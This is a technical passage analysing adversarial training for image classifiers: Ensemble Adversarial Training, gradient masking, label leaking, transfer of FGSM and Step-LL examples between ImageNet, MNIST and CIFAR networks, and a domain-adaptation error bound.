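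A fixed source is good at penalising misleading gradients. If a source's gradient has a positive sign in the single-pixel network, the transferred example is x + 0.1, and its loss is 1. The first-order formula predicts a fall of 0.1, because the target's slope at x is −1, but the actual loss rises by 0.98. The target can therefore no longer keep a low training loss by having a gradient that points away from the harmful side. If every source has a negative sign, however, they all supply x − 0.1 and the degenerate solution is not penalised. There are only two corners to cover with one pixel, but there are 2ⁿ with n pixels, and each source supplies one of them per image at a given ε.

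This suggests a reason to keep some self-generated examples. When the loss is nearly linear, self-generated FGSM examples penalise the full worst-case gain ε‖g‖₁, whatever its direction. However, the network can avoid this penalty if its loss becomes curved near the image. Transferred examples leave most directions untested but do not depend on that curvature. The mixture covers more than either type alone, but a network can still have a misleading gradient at an image and high loss only at corners that no source supplies.

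Tramèr and colleagues' claim that the target cannot weaken a fixed source's examples is literally true, but fixing the source does not rule out the target learning to infer the correct label from the perturbation, as in label leaking. *Bilateral Adversarial Training* (2018) describes this as a shortcut in single-step training. Step-LL removes the most direct clue to the label but may leave others, because a source's least likely class can still be related to the correct one. For example, a network shown a sled dog might regularly rank the same few kitchen utensils last. A fixed source's perturbations repeat, so the target has many chances to learn them. This failure is possible but not demonstrated.

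The claim also does not cover the self-generated examples, whose strength still depends on θ. Ensemble Adversarial Training therefore reduces the incentive for gradient masking but does not eliminate it, and Tramèr and colleagues likewise describe a decrease in masking.

### The domain-adaptation bound

To support the last step, Tramèr and colleagues borrow from domain adaptation, the study of models that are trained on data from one or more sources and then applied to data from a different target distribution. In their theorem, each source is a distribution 𝒜ᵢ of adversarial examples, made by perturbing labelled images from the data using source model i and keeping the correct labels. The target 𝒜* is the distribution that a future attacker produces in the same way, using some other model or attack. The developer trains on N examples, divided equally among k sources.

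Theorem 5 of their paper states that, with probability at least 1 − p over the training sample, every network h in the class ℋ satisfies

R(h, 𝒜*) ≤ R̂(h, 𝒜_train) + disc(𝒜_train, 𝒜*) + 2R_N(ℋ) + O(√(ln(1/p)/N))

The left side is the risk, which is the expected loss on the future attacker's examples. ℋ is the class of all networks the developer's architecture can represent.

The first term on the right is the training risk, the average loss on the N transferred examples. It is the only term the developer lowers directly. The theorem assumes a bounded loss, so it applies to the error rate but not to ordinary cross-entropy, which can grow without limit.

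The second term is the discrepancy, a way of comparing two distributions that Mansour, Mohri and Rostamizadeh introduced in *Domain Adaptation* (2009). Any two networks in ℋ agree on some fraction of the examples from 𝒜ᵢ and some fraction of those from 𝒜*. The discrepancy for source i is the largest difference between these fractions over all pairs of networks. If some pair agrees on 90% of the first set and 60% of the second, the discrepancy is at least 0.3. Theorem 5 uses the average discrepancy over the k sources. Tramèr and colleagues take a small discrepancy to mean that both kinds of attack would rank networks in a similar order of robustness.

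Because the term is an average, adding a source raises it if that source resembles the future attacker less than the existing sources do on average. For example, if two sources each have a discrepancy of 0.1, adding a third at 0.4 raises the average from 0.1 to 0.2. A varied set of sources may help in practice, but this bound does not explain why it would.

The third term contains the Rademacher complexity, R_N(ℋ), which Mansour and colleagues describe as a function class's ability to fit noise. It is computed by assigning +1 or −1 to each training example by coin toss, finding the function in the class that correlates best with those signs, and averaging that correlation over many tosses. A class with few functions scores near zero. If losses lie between 0 and 1, a class that can produce any pattern of errors on the sample scores about ½, because it contains a function with loss 1 wherever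 the coin gave +1 and loss 0 elsewhere. Twice that is 1, and an error rate can never exceed 1, so the bound is uninformative. Tramèr and colleagues note that the complexity tends to zero as N grows. But when a network can fit arbitrary labels on its training set, N is still too small for the bound to be useful.

The last term allows for an unlucky sample. Theorem 5 follows from a bound in *Generalization Bounds for Domain Adaptation* (Zhang, Zhang and Ye, 2013), which gives the term's exact size. With losses between 0 and 1 and equal shares from each source, it is √(ln(1/p)/(2N)). For a million independent examples and p = 0.01, that is about 0.0015, which is negligible here.

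More data can shrink the complexity and sampling terms but not the discrepancy. Zhang and colleagues prove that the gap between training risk and target risk converges to zero only if the distributions match in the relevant sense. Otherwise, their bound on the gap cannot fall below the discrepancy. Suppose a network misclassifies 10% of its transferred training examples and the complexity term is negligible. The bound on its future error rate is then about 15% if the discrepancy is 0.05, and about 70% if it is 0.6.

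Theorem 5 also has unstated assumptions. Zhang and colleagues use a broader measure of distance and show that it is at most the discrepancy plus a term for differences in labelling. Theorem 5 has no labelling term, which is reasonable if the perturbations are too small to change what an image shows, because the same rule then gives the correct label under every attack. Mansour and colleagues' own bound reveals a further condition, since it includes the disagreement between the best network for the source distribution and the best network for the target distribution. If resisting the borrowed attacks and resisting the future one require different networks, low training risk is of little use.

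### Why the bound does not reach the worst case

The theorem allows any future attack, including one that isn't transferred or whose perturbations exceed ε, because the discrepancy term accounts for the difference from the transferred examples. But the discrepancy can be large. Suppose the trained network h misclassifies 5% of the transferred examples and 100% of the examples from a white-box attack on h, while ℋ contains a robust network that classifies all of these images correctly. The two networks agree on 95% of the transferred examples and on none of the white-box ones, so the discrepancy is at least 0.95, and the bound on the error rate is at least 0.05 + 0.95 = 1. Whenever ℋ contains such a network, the discrepancy is at least as large as the increase in error that the developer wants to rule out.

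A large class of networks makes this more likely, since the discrepancy is a maximum over pairs of networks in the class. *Multiple Source Domain Adaptation with Adversarial Training of Neural Networks* (2017) notes that restricting the class can make the discrepancy small, but may leave no network that performs well on both distributions.

The developer usually cannot check the discrepancy in advance either. Mansour and colleagues show how to estimate it from finite samples, but they assume the learner has unlabelled examples from the target distribution. The developer has no examples from an attacker who has not yet appeared. They can use other public models as stand-ins, but a small discrepancy for those is little evidence that it will be small for an attacker who uses a different method.

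The proof also simplifies the training procedure by assuming that the network trains only on examples from the fixed models. Tramèr and colleagues write that it extends easily to clean and self-generated data. Clean images pose no difficulty, because their distribution is fixed. But the distribution of self-generated examples changes with every update, and most of the examples in a training run came from parameters that the finished network no longer has. An extension would have to account for this dependence on the network being trained, which the borrowed examples were meant to avoid.

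Tramèr and colleagues are fairly cautious about the result. Their informal version bounds the error only against a future attacker who is not "much stronger", on average, than the fixed attackers used in training. They would have preferred a guarantee against arbitrary attackers, but judged stronger formal guarantees out of reach for tasks on the scale of ImageNet and turned to experiments.

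## Measurements: masked gradients and the strength of transferred examples

On ImageNet, Tramèr and colleagues measured how much training on self-generated examples distorts a network's gradient, and how much examples transferred from another network damage its accuracy. They mainly tested the Inception v3 that Kurakin and colleagues had trained on Step-LL examples the year before, and they trained an Inception ResNet v2 the same way. All of each network's adversarial training examples came from its own gradient. Most tests used a perturbation budget of 16/256.

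### How much of the loss one step reaches

Tramèr and colleagues took 1,000 random test images and compared the loss after a Step-LL attack with the loss after an iterative attack on the same network.

| Network | Adversarial examples in training | Step-LL loss as a share of the iterative attack's loss |
|---|---|---|
| Inception v3 | none | 19% |
| Inception v3 | self-generated | 7% |
| Inception v3 (ens3) | one third self-generated | 13% |
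| Inception v3 (ens4) | one quarter self-generated | 18% |
| Inception ResNet v2 | none | 17% |
| Inception ResNet v2 | self-generated | 8% |
| Inception ResNet v2 (ens) | one third self-generated | 14% |

The paper reports that Step-LL gets "within 19% of the optimum loss" on the standard Inception v3, meaning that it reaches about a fifth of that loss. The phrase would normally mean at least 81%, but then the change to 7% would make Step-LL a better attack on the adversarially trained network, and the paper presents it as a worse one. The appendix also describes the same quantity on MNIST as a ratio between the two losses.

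These shares are also upper limits, because they are measured against the iterative attack's loss rather than the true maximum loss. A stronger attack would make every share smaller.

A fifth of the maximum loss is often enough to change the predicted label, because cross-entropy has no upper bound. Suppose the iterative attack raises the loss on an image to 20, which gives the correct class a probability of about two in a billion. At a loss of 3.8, or 19% of that, the probability is still only 2%, and the network almost certainly misclassifies the image. At 7%, the loss is 1.4 and the probability is 25%, which may be enough for the correct class to rank first. The ratio is therefore a much stricter measure than the error rate, and it is the relevant one for the inner maximization.

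The ratio rises as the share of self-generated examples falls, and ens4's ratio is close to the standard network's. This fits the claim that separating the attack from the network reduces masking. But the standard network has the highest ratio of the four Inception v3 models and no robustness, so a high ratio shows only that the gradient is informative.

The results on MNIST were similar. Training on FGSM examples cut the ratio from 17% to 0% for one convolutional network and from 25% to 0% for another. For a fully connected network, the ratio fell from 49% to 16%, which Tramèr and colleagues attribute to the network remaining nearly linear even after training. A third convolutional network, which had input dropout (a layer that discards a random fraction of the pixels during training), kept a ratio of 8%. Without that layer the ratio was 1%. Dropout varies the perturbations each time a training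 example is used, much as changing the source model does, but it is known to lower accuracy considerably on ImageNet, so Tramèr and colleagues did not use it there.

### The direction and size of the gradient

A low ratio can occur because the gradient points the wrong way or because the loss is so flat around the image that a single gradient gives little information. Tramèr and colleagues checked both. The average cosine similarity between the single-step and iterative perturbations was 0.13 on the standard Inception v3 and 0.02 on the Step-LL-trained one. If both attacks moved every pixel value by the full budget, they would agree on the direction for 56.5% of the values on the standard model and 51% on the Step-LL-trained one, compared with 50% by chance.

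The average gradient norm rose from 0.10 to 0.17, so a flatter loss surface does not explain the change. A linear approximation would predict more damage from a step of the same size. That prediction fails because the loss surface bends sharply close to the image, as plots of the loss around individual images show.

### A random step before the gradient

R+Step-LL is the R+FGSM attack with a Step-LL move in place of the FGSM move. In the ImageNet tests, its random move and its gradient move were 8/256 each. Tramèr and colleagues compared it on 10,000 images with a two-step attack that differs only in its first move, which is also 8/256 but follows the gradient. The table gives top-1 error rates.

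| Network | Step-LL | R+Step-LL | Two gradient steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inception v4 | 60.2% | 70.5% | 78.5% |
| Inception v3 | 69.6% | 80.0% | 86.3% |
| Inception v3, Step-LL-trained | 26.6% | 64.8% | 58.3% |
| Inception ResNet v2 | 50.7% | 56.3% | 69.9% |
| Inception ResNet v2, Step-LL-trained | 21.4% | 37.5% | 41.6% |

The random step strengthened the attack against every network, which suggests that the loss is generally less smooth right at the image than a short distance away. It added about 10 percentage points on the standard Inception v3 and 38 on the Step-LL-trained one, even though it used half of the perturbation budget on noise.

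On the Step-LL-trained Inception v3, a random step followed by a gradient step worked better than two gradient steps, and Tramèr and colleagues concluded that the model's local gradients are worse than random directions for finding adversarial examples. The reverse was true on the Step-LL-trained Inception ResNet v2, where two gradient steps worked better, by 41.6% to 37.5%, so the masking there was milder.

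Ensemble Adversarial Training's transferred examples reduced gradient masking, so two gradient steps again did more harm than R+Step-LL, as they usually do. The networks still did not resist either attack. Tramèr and colleagues report white-box error rates under R+Step-LL and iterated Step-LL similar to those of the Step-LL-trained Inception v3.

The random step also exposed gradient masking on MNIST. An FGSM-trained network without input dropout had an error rate of 4.3% under FGSM and 40.6% under R+FGSM. With input dropout, the two rates were 11.6% and 11.1%.

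Tramèr and colleagues also trained a network on R+FGSM, which still needs only one gradient, for 100 epochs on MNIST. The network classified more than 90% of R+FGSM examples correctly, but only 18.0% of 20-step PGD examples. An attack that reveals masking in networks trained on other examples can therefore be a poor approximation of the worst-case perturbation for a network trained on that attack.

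### Counting adversarial directions

Tramèr and colleagues estimated the number of directions in which a network is vulnerable around an image. They looked for sets of perturbations at right angles to one another, each of which uses the full budget and changes the label.

They built the perturbations from the sign of the gradient. For four directions, they used the patterns (1, 1, 1, −1), (1, 1, −1, 1), (1, −1, 1, 1) and (−1, 1, 1, 1), which are orthogonal to each other. They assigned the pixel values at random to the four positions, multiplied each entry by the sign of the gradient at that pixel, and scaled by ε. Each perturbation agrees with FGSM on three quarters of the pixel values, so its expected first-order gain is half of the maximum. With k directions, the expected gain is 1/√k of the maximum, and they proved that k orthogonal sign patterns cannot all be better aligned with the signed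 gradient than this. Suitable patterns exist only for certain k, and they used 4, 16, 36, 64 and 100.

The search covered 500 correctly classified images at budgets of 4, 10 and 16 grey levels. It found more than 50 adversarial directions for 30% of the images on the standard Inception v3. Finding that many requires a pattern of at least 64 directions, in which each perturbation has an expected gain of at most an eighth of the maximum. So for many images, a small fraction of the maximum gain is enough to change the label.

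At budgets of 10 and above, the search found no adversarial direction for about 80% of the images on the Step-LL-trained Inception v3, and at least 90 directions for most of the others. On ens3, only a small fraction of images had many adversarial directions, and Tramèr and colleagues concluded that ens3 was more robust.

That conclusion needs care because the search relies on the local gradient. If it finds no adversarial directions for an image, the image may be safe or the gradient may be misleading, and the paper favors the second explanation for the Step-LL-trained network. The other measurements suggest less masking in ens3, so its low count is better evidence. However, ens3's high error under white-box iterative attacks shows that harmful perturbations remain that the search does not cover.

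### What a test for masking can establish

Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, drew up a list of five warning signs:

- single-step attacks do better than iterative ones;
- black-box attacks do better than white-box ones;
- attacks with no limit on the perturbation fail to reach 100% success;
- random sampling finds adversarial examples where gradient-based attacks find none;
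- a larger budget does not raise the success rate.

Masked gradients can produce results that would be impossible if the attack worked properly. A white-box attacker can do everything that a black-box attacker can, so if a model's error is lower under a white-box attack than under a black-box one, the white-box attack has missed adversarial examples that exist. Athalye and colleagues examined nine defences accepted at a 2018 conference, all of which were claimed to have white-box robustness. They found that seven relied on misleading or unusable gradients, and they broke six of those completely and the other partially. They left out Ensemble Adversarial Training because it is claimed to be secure only against black-box attacks.

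Whether the Step-LL-trained Inception v3 shows signs of gradient masking depends on which attacks an evaluator runs. The network had a higher error rate on Step-LL examples transferred from Inception v4 (36.3%) than on those made with its own gradient (26.6%), which is the second sign on the list. The first sign is missing, because error rises to 58.3% with two gradient steps, and Kurakin and colleagues measured 98.5% with 20. An evaluator who ran only the 20-step attack would find no robustness and no sign of a problem with the gradients. The masking mainly affects single steps from the original image, but the network was trained on examples made with those steps.

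Passing all five tests does not prove that a defence works. In *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) show that Parametric Noise Injection, which adds random noise of learned strength inside a network, passes all five but fails against a stronger attack. On 100 ImageNet classes at 4/255, the defence appeared to raise a ResNet-50's accuracy under 10-step PGD from 50.9% to 60.6%. When the attack averaged the gradient over 25 draws of the noise at each step, accuracy was 44.5%, lower than without the defence.

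A network without masked gradients may still not be very robust. Athalye and colleagues found no obfuscated gradients in cascade adversarial training, in which a network trains on single-step examples and on iterative examples transferred from another network. Yet its accuracy on CIFAR-10 was only 15% at a perturbation budget of 0.015, while the network of Mądry and colleagues kept 47% at 0.031, about twice that budget. These diagnostics can discredit a robustness figure, but when a network passes them, the evaluator still has to find the strongest attack.

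### Label leaking

Single-step training has a second fault that, like masking, produces high accuracy on the training attack, but through a different mechanism. Kurakin and colleagues trained one Inception v3 model on FGSM examples and another on Step-LL examples, then tested each on the attack used to train it.

| Training and test attack | Clean accuracy | ε = 2 | ε = 4 | ε = 8 | ε = 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
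| FGSM | 76.6% | 86.2% | 87.6% | 88.7% | 87.0% |
| Step-LL | 77.3% | 72.8% | 73.1% | 73.4% | 72.0% |

The FGSM-trained network was about ten percentage points more accurate on attacked images than on clean ones. This effect is called label leaking. The network misclassified at least a tenth of the test images when they were clean, but classified them correctly once the attack had added a trace of the correct label. A single-step perturbation is apparently simple and predictable enough for the network to learn to infer the label from it.

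Kurakin and colleagues define label leaking for each image separately, which reveals leaks that overall accuracy can hide. A label has leaked if the network correctly classifies an adversarial example made using the true label but misclassifies one made from the same image without it. They re-examined the 2014 MNIST classifier of Goodfellow and colleagues and found 79 leaked labels among 10,000 test images at ε = 0.3. Nobody had noticed them because the attack caused many more errors than it prevented.

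Iterative attacks that use the true label did not cause leaking, presumably because their output is less predictable. For testing, Kurakin and colleagues recommend replacing the true label in FGSM with the network's own prediction, but training with that substitution worked poorly on ImageNet. In a shorter set of runs, a network trained on predicted-label FGSM classified 40.0% of ordinary FGSM examples correctly at ε = 16, compared with 36.7% for a network without adversarial training and 72.2% for one trained on Step-LL.

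An evaluator can tell leaking from masking by showing the examples to an undefended network, because only masking makes them weak there too.

### How often examples transfer

Kurakin and colleagues measured transfer between two copies of Inception v3 that differed only in their random initialization and the order of their training images. They computed adversarial versions of 1,000 random test images at ε = 16 and reported two figures, the target model's error rate on all 1,000 adversarial images and the transfer rate. For the transfer rate, they kept only the images that the source model classified correctly without an attack and misclassified with it, then calculated the share of these adversarial examples that fooled the target. This filtering matches an attacker who tests examples on their own model and sends only the ones that work.

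| Attack | Source's own error | Transfer rate after prefiltering | Target's error, no filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 65% | 56% | 52% |
| I-FGSM | 78% | 46% | 51% |
| Iterated Step-LL | 100% | 13% | 32% |

The attack that did the most damage to the source model transferred worst. Kurakin and colleagues suggest that iterative attacks overfit to the parameters of the network they run on.

However, the filter exaggerates FGSM's lead over I-FGSM. FGSM fools the source on fewer images, and the ones that pass the filter are probably easier to attack. Without the filter, the two attacks cause almost the same top-1 error on the target, but FGSM still causes more top-5 error, 28% against 17%.

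Inception v3 misclassifies about 22% of clean images, which accounts for most of the unfiltered 32% error rate for iterated Step-LL. The attack causes errors on 13% of the other 78%, adding only ten percentage points.

A developer who trains on transferred examples does not filter them first, so the unfiltered column better reflects what the network will train on. In that column, FGSM examples are only slightly weaker than I-FGSM examples from the same source, and they require a twentieth of the gradient computations.

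Kurakin and colleagues inferred from these results that their adversarially trained network would be fairly safe against black-box attackers, since it resisted single-step attacks and iterative attacks did not transfer well. Tramèr and colleagues tested this by transferring Step-LL examples between five networks. The table gives top-1 error on 10,000 images with a perturbation limit of 16/256, and "adv" marks the networks trained on Step-LL examples.

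| Target | From Inception v4 | From Inception v3 | From Inception v3 (adv) | From Inception ResNet v2 | From Inception ResNet v2 (adv) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inception v4 | 60.2% | 39.2% | 31.1% | 36.6% | 30.9% |
| Inception v3 | 43.8% | 69.6% | 36.4% | 42.1% | 35.1% |
| Inception v3 (adv) | 36.3% | 35.6% | 26.6% | 35.2% | 35.9% |
| Inception ResNet v2 | 38.0% | 38.0% | 30.8% | 50.7% | 31.9% |
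| Inception ResNet v2 (adv) | 31.0% | 30.3% | 25.7% | 30.6% | 21.4% |

Each standard network is most vulnerable to single-step attacks computed from its own gradient. The two Step-LL-trained networks appear to resist white-box single-step attacks, but this resistance does not extend to attacks computed on other networks, all of which do more harm.

The columns for the Step-LL-trained sources show that their examples are weaker even against networks with no defence. For example, Inception v4 has an error rate of 39.2% on examples from the standard Inception v3 and 31.1% on examples from the Step-LL-trained version. This is direct evidence that the trained networks produce poor attacks, rather than merely recognising the attack they trained on.

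The random step, which helps a white-box attacker, weakened the transferred attack. R+Step-LL examples from Inception v4 gave the Step-LL-trained Inception v3 an error rate of 31.4%, five percentage points lower than plain Step-LL examples did.

### Borrowed examples and the worst case

These figures allow a rough test of the claim that examples from another model are good approximations to the inner maximization. The standard Inception v3 misclassifies 22.0% of clean images. Step-LL examples from Inception v4 raise its error rate to 43.8%, Step-LL examples made with its own gradient raise it to 69.6%, and iterated Step-LL raises it to about 99%. I-FGSM reaches only 78–79%, so the 99% does not describe iterative attacks in general. The transferred examples therefore produce about 28% of the increase in error that iterated Step-LL produces, and the white-box single-step examples produce about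 62%.

Error rates overstate the strength of transferred examples, because a modest loss can be enough to change the predicted label. Even the white-box single-step attack reached only 19% of the iterative attack's loss on this network. Tramèr and colleagues don't give this ratio for transferred examples, but it is probably lower, because those examples fool the network on far fewer images.

*Delving into Transferable Adversarial Examples and Black-box Attacks* (2016) found that the gradient directions of different ImageNet models were almost orthogonal for most images, with cosines close to zero for every pair. The cosine is an imperfect guide to transfer under an L∞ constraint, but if the two models' gradient signs agreed on 52% of the target gradient's total absolute value, a transferred FGSM example would achieve only 4% of the maximum first-order increase in the target's loss.

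The case for training on transferred examples looks stronger once training has begun to mask the gradient. On the Step-LL-trained Inception v3, the network's own Step-LL examples raise the error by 4.6 percentage points over clean images, and those from Inception v4 raise it by 14.3. A twenty-step gradient attack raises it by about 76. The transferred examples thus raise the error about three times as much as the network's own, but only about a fifth as much as the long attack. They are a reasonable replacement for a training attack that has stopped working, but a poor substitute for the worst case, contrary to the claim that they approximate it well.

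### Transfer between newer architectures

The networks of 2016 and 2017 were similar, and four of the five in the transfer table above shared a design with another. Attacks often transfer much less well between networks whose designs differ more. Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification*, computed attacks on a ResNet-50 for 1,000 ImageNet images at 16/255. They tested them on convolutional networks and on vision transformers, which divide an image into patches and learn how the patches relate. I-FGSM took ten steps.

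| Target | Type | FGSM | I-FGSM |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 (white-box) | convolutional | 49.2% | 99.6% |
| VGG-16 | convolutional | 54.6% | 36.5% |
| MobileNet-v2 | convolutional | 48.2% | 33.6% |
| Inception v3 | convolutional | 32.8% | 17.7% |
| Swin | transformer | 19.4% | 15.7% |
| Visformer | transformer | 18.7% | 14.4% |
| PiT | transformer | 14.1% | 11.7% |
| ViT | transformer | 11.9% | 7.5% |

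The old pattern still holds, with I-FGSM fooling the source network on nearly every image but fooling every other network less often than FGSM does. FGSM even fooled VGG-16 more often than the ResNet-50 on which it was computed, so a single step is a crude attack on its own source. But FGSM caused an error of 12–19% on the transformers, so a developer who trained one of them on single-step examples from a ResNet would be training mostly on images that it already classifies correctly. Newer iterative attacks transfer much better, and the best gradient-based one in the benchmark fooled the same ViT on 68.4% of images, but they lack the computational speed that made single-step attacks attractive.

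How well attacks transfer depends on the task as well as on how much the models' designs differ. On medical images, *Beyond Attack Success Rate* (2026) reports success rates of 91.1–93.4% for attacks transferred between vision transformers and 72–82.4% between convolutional networks. A developer therefore cannot rely on a single transfer rate to predict how strong transferred examples will be.

The strength of transferred examples also depends on how the source model was trained, and recent evidence on this differs from the 2017 evidence. In *Defense That Attacks*, Awad, Mohamed and Gomaa (2025) trained 36 architectures with "free" adversarial training, which replays each batch several times and uses every gradient computation to update both the perturbation and the network. They then transferred an iterative attack at 16/255 from small models to larger ones. The table shows the target models'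 average accuracy, so a lower figure means a stronger attack.

| Source | Standard targets | Adversarially trained targets |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 32.88% | 48.09% |
| Adversarially trained | 26.58% | 13.16% |

Adversarially trained sources produced the stronger examples, whereas the Step-LL-trained sources of 2017 produced weaker ones. Masking may explain the difference, because training against a multi-step attack is less likely to leave a network with misleading gradients. Awad and colleagues instead attribute it to the features the networks learn. In their visualisations, the robust models relied on whole parts of an animal, such as its head and legs, while the standard ones relied on texture. An attack on a robust model would therefore disturb features that other models share.

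Two features of the experiment limit the comparison. The robust targets were trained at 2/255, an eighth of the test budget, which helps explain how far their accuracy fell. The attack was also iterative, with momentum and gradients averaged over darkened copies of the image, so the result may not carry over to Step-LL. If it does, a developer could strengthen transferred examples by choosing robust source models, but someone would first have to train those models on multi-step attacks.

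## Controlled experiments: robustness to attacks from held-out models

Transferred single-step examples are much weaker than worst-case attacks, but training on them may still protect a network against other transferred attacks. In 2017, Tramèr and colleagues tested this on ImageNet with attacks from models that had not been used to generate the training examples.

### The ImageNet test

The experiment used 10,000 random test images and a perturbation budget of 16/256. The attacks came from Inception v4, ResNet v1-50, ResNet v2-101, and an ensemble of all three treated as one model. The experiment ran Step-LL, R+Step-LL, FGSM, I-FGSM and PGD on each of these four sources, giving 20 attacks. PGD used a loss based on the margin between the correct class's score and the highest competing score. Each network's result is its highest error rate across the 20 attacks.

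The table gives top-1 error rates. The last column is the worst transferred error minus the clean error.

| Network | Adversarial examples in training | Clean | White-box Step-LL | Worst transferred attack | Added by the attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inception v3 | none | 22.0% | 69.6% | 51.2% | 29.2 |
| Inception v3 | self-generated | 22.0% | 26.6% | 40.8% | 18.8 |
| Inception v3 (ens3) | two fixed sources and itself | 23.6% | 30.0% | 34.0% | 10.4 |
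| Inception v3 (ens4) | three fixed sources and itself | 24.2% | 43.3% | 33.4% | 9.2 |
| Inception ResNet v2 | none | 19.6% | 50.7% | 44.4% | 24.8 |
| Inception ResNet v2 | self-generated | 19.8% | 21.4% | 34.5% | 14.7 |
| Inception ResNet v2 (ens) | two fixed sources and itself | 20.2% | 26.0% | 27.0% | 6.8 |

Training on self-generated examples removed 36–41% of the error that the worst transferred attack added to an undefended network, while Ensemble Adversarial Training removed 64–73%. Top-5 error followed the same pattern. Under the worst attack, Inception ResNet v2 had a top-5 error of 17.8% without a defence, 11.7% with self-generated examples and 7.9% with Ensemble Adversarial Training, compared with about 5% on clean images.

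FGSM was the strongest of the five attacks. The iterative attacks and R+Step-LL transferred less well, and attacking the three held-out models together was no more effective than attacking them one at a time. So although the test included PGD, the worst-case column mostly measures resistance to single-step attacks, which produce examples similar to those used in training. It is a much weaker measure of resistance to an attacker who finds a way to make iterative examples transfer.

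However, training on transferred attacks raised clean error by 1.6 and 2.2 percentage points on Inception v3, and by 0.4 on Inception ResNet v2, compared with training on self-generated examples. White-box Step-LL error also rose, from 26.6% to 43.3% with three fixed sources, partly because gradient masking had kept the 26.6% artificially low. The network trained on self-generated examples had an error rate 14 points higher under transferred attacks than under the white-box attack, whereas on ens4 the white-box attack was again the stronger one. None of these networks had any useful robustness against white-box iterative attacks.

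### Sources the test left out

All the held-out models were undefended convolutional networks from the same design families as the training sources, so the results apply to an attacker who downloads an ordinary image classifier of that period. The only test of attacks from a defended source was a check in which examples from ens4 did not defeat ens3.

The held-out models were also fully trained, and a source model's stage of training affects how strong its attacks are. *Gray-box Adversarial Training* attacked ensemble-trained CIFAR-100 networks with FGSM examples from held-out models at every stage of their training. (CIFAR-100 resembles CIFAR-10 but has 100 classes.) Examples from early checkpoints lowered accuracy by about 15–20%. An attacker needs less compute to produce an early checkpoint than a fully trained model.

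The most serious gap in the comparison with iterative training is that the ImageNet table contains no network trained on iterative attacks. Nobody had yet made PGD training work on ImageNet. Ensemble Adversarial Training outperformed an undefended network and the 2016 recipe, but these are weak baselines.

### MNIST

The MNIST experiments used four architectures. A, B and C are convolutional, D is fully connected, and only B has input dropout. Tramèr and colleagues trained each architecture for 12 epochs at ε = 0.3 in three ways: on self-generated adversarial examples alone, on those plus examples from one fixed model of the same architecture, and on those plus examples from three fixed models of different architectures. They then ran FGSM, I-FGSM and PGD on fresh copies of all four architectures, which gave 12 transferred attacks. Clean error stayed between 0.7% and 2.6%.

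| Architecture | Worst error: self-generated | One source | Three sources | Average error: self-generated | One source | Three sources |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10.8% | 6.6% | 6.5% | 7.7% | 5.2% | 4.3% |
| B | 8.9% | 6.8% | 8.8% | 5.5% | 5.3% | 5.1% |
| C | 29.3% | 17.2% | 14.5% | 18.7% | 10.7% | 8.4% |
| D | 32.5% | 38.6% | 29.8% | 23.5% | 28.0% | 15.6% |

These conditions are easier than those on ImageNet. A network with three fixed source models was trained on examples from three of the four architectures later used to attack it, though from different copies, so only a quarter of the attacks came from a new architecture.

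For D, adding one source network raised the worst error from 32.5% to 38.6% and the average from 23.5% to 28.0%. A likely reason is that the source was another fully connected network. In a separate test of D after training on self-generated examples, FGSM examples from a second D caused 21.8% error, while those from convolutional networks caused 28–32%. The added examples therefore trained D against the weakest of the transferred attacks, and they replaced some of the self-generated examples.

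MNIST is also a poor guide to harder tasks, as Tramèr and colleagues point out. More than 80% of the pixel values in an average image are exactly 0 or 1, and only 6% lie between 0.2 and 0.8. Rounding every pixel to 0 or 1 therefore undoes nearly all of a perturbation of up to 0.3. When they applied this rounding to a network without adversarial training, a white-box I-FGSM attack caused at most 11.4% error. Architecture C had a higher error rate than that under transferred attacks, even with three sources.

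### Decoupling or diversity

Tramèr and colleagues credit most of the gain to decoupling the attack from the network being trained, and only a little to the diversity of sources. On ImageNet, the evidence is the small difference between ens3 and ens4, where a third fixed source lowered the worst error from 34.0% to 33.4%. With 10,000 images, each figure has a margin of error of about 0.9 points. The share of self-generated examples also fell, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of diversity.

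Longer training could also explain the advantage over training on self-generated examples. The two ensemble-trained Inception v3 networks needed about 280 epochs, against 187 for the Step-LL-trained one, and because their batches were half the size, they received three times as many parameter updates. No run gave the older method that many updates. The Inception ResNet v2 result makes it unlikely that the extra epochs account for most of the advantage. That network trained for 175 epochs, only slightly more than the roughly 160 a baseline needed to converge, and its worst error still fell by 7.5 points, compared with 6.8 for ens3.

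MNIST offers a better test of decoupling, because a single source of the same architecture adds very little diversity. If transferred examples help by reducing masking, they should help most where masking was worst, and they did. The loss ratios showed severe masking on models A and C and milder masking on B and D. Training with one source cut the average error on transferred attacks by about a third on A and by more than 40% on C, but left it almost unchanged on B and raised it on D.

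The claim about diversity is less well supported. Going from one source to three reduced the average error on every architecture, by 44% on D. Some of this reduction must come from overlap between the training sources and the attackers' architectures, and B's worst error went up. But diversity accounted for all of the improvement on D. Diversity seems to matter little when the first few sources already resemble the attacker's model, as the Inception and ResNet networks did on ImageNet, and a lot when they don't.

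### Borrowing iterative examples from a defended network

If single-step examples are too weak, a developer could train on stronger ones made from another network. *Cascade Adversarial Machine Learning Regularized with a Unified Embedding* (Na, Ko and Mukhopadhyay, 2017) proposed taking iterative examples from a network that has already had adversarial training, because I-FGSM examples transferred well between networks with the same defence.

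In cascade training, the developer first trains a network on its own Step-LL examples, then attacks it with I-FGSM on the training images, at budgets from 1 to 16 grey levels, and stores the results. A second network, started from the same initial weights, trains on a random mixture of those stored images and its own Step-LL examples. In the experiments, the first network's training also penalized the distance between its internal representations of a clean image and of the adversarial version.

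Na and colleagues compared this with the other two methods on CIFAR-10, using 110-layer ResNets. The table gives accuracy, except for the Carlini–Wagner attack, a slow optimization that searches for the smallest successful perturbation. For that attack, it gives the number of images, out of 100, for which that perturbation exceeded 4 grey levels.

| Training | Clean | White-box I-FGSM, ε = 2 | White-box I-FGSM, ε = 4 | Carlini–Wagner, ε = 4 | I-FGSM from an undefended network, ε = 16 |
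|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-generated | 92.3% | 59.4% | 9.2% | 4 | 70.5% |
| Ensemble | 92.3% | 63.5% | 21.1% | 6 | 77.9% |
| Cascade | 92.3% | 69.3% | 33.4% | 5 | 56.4% |

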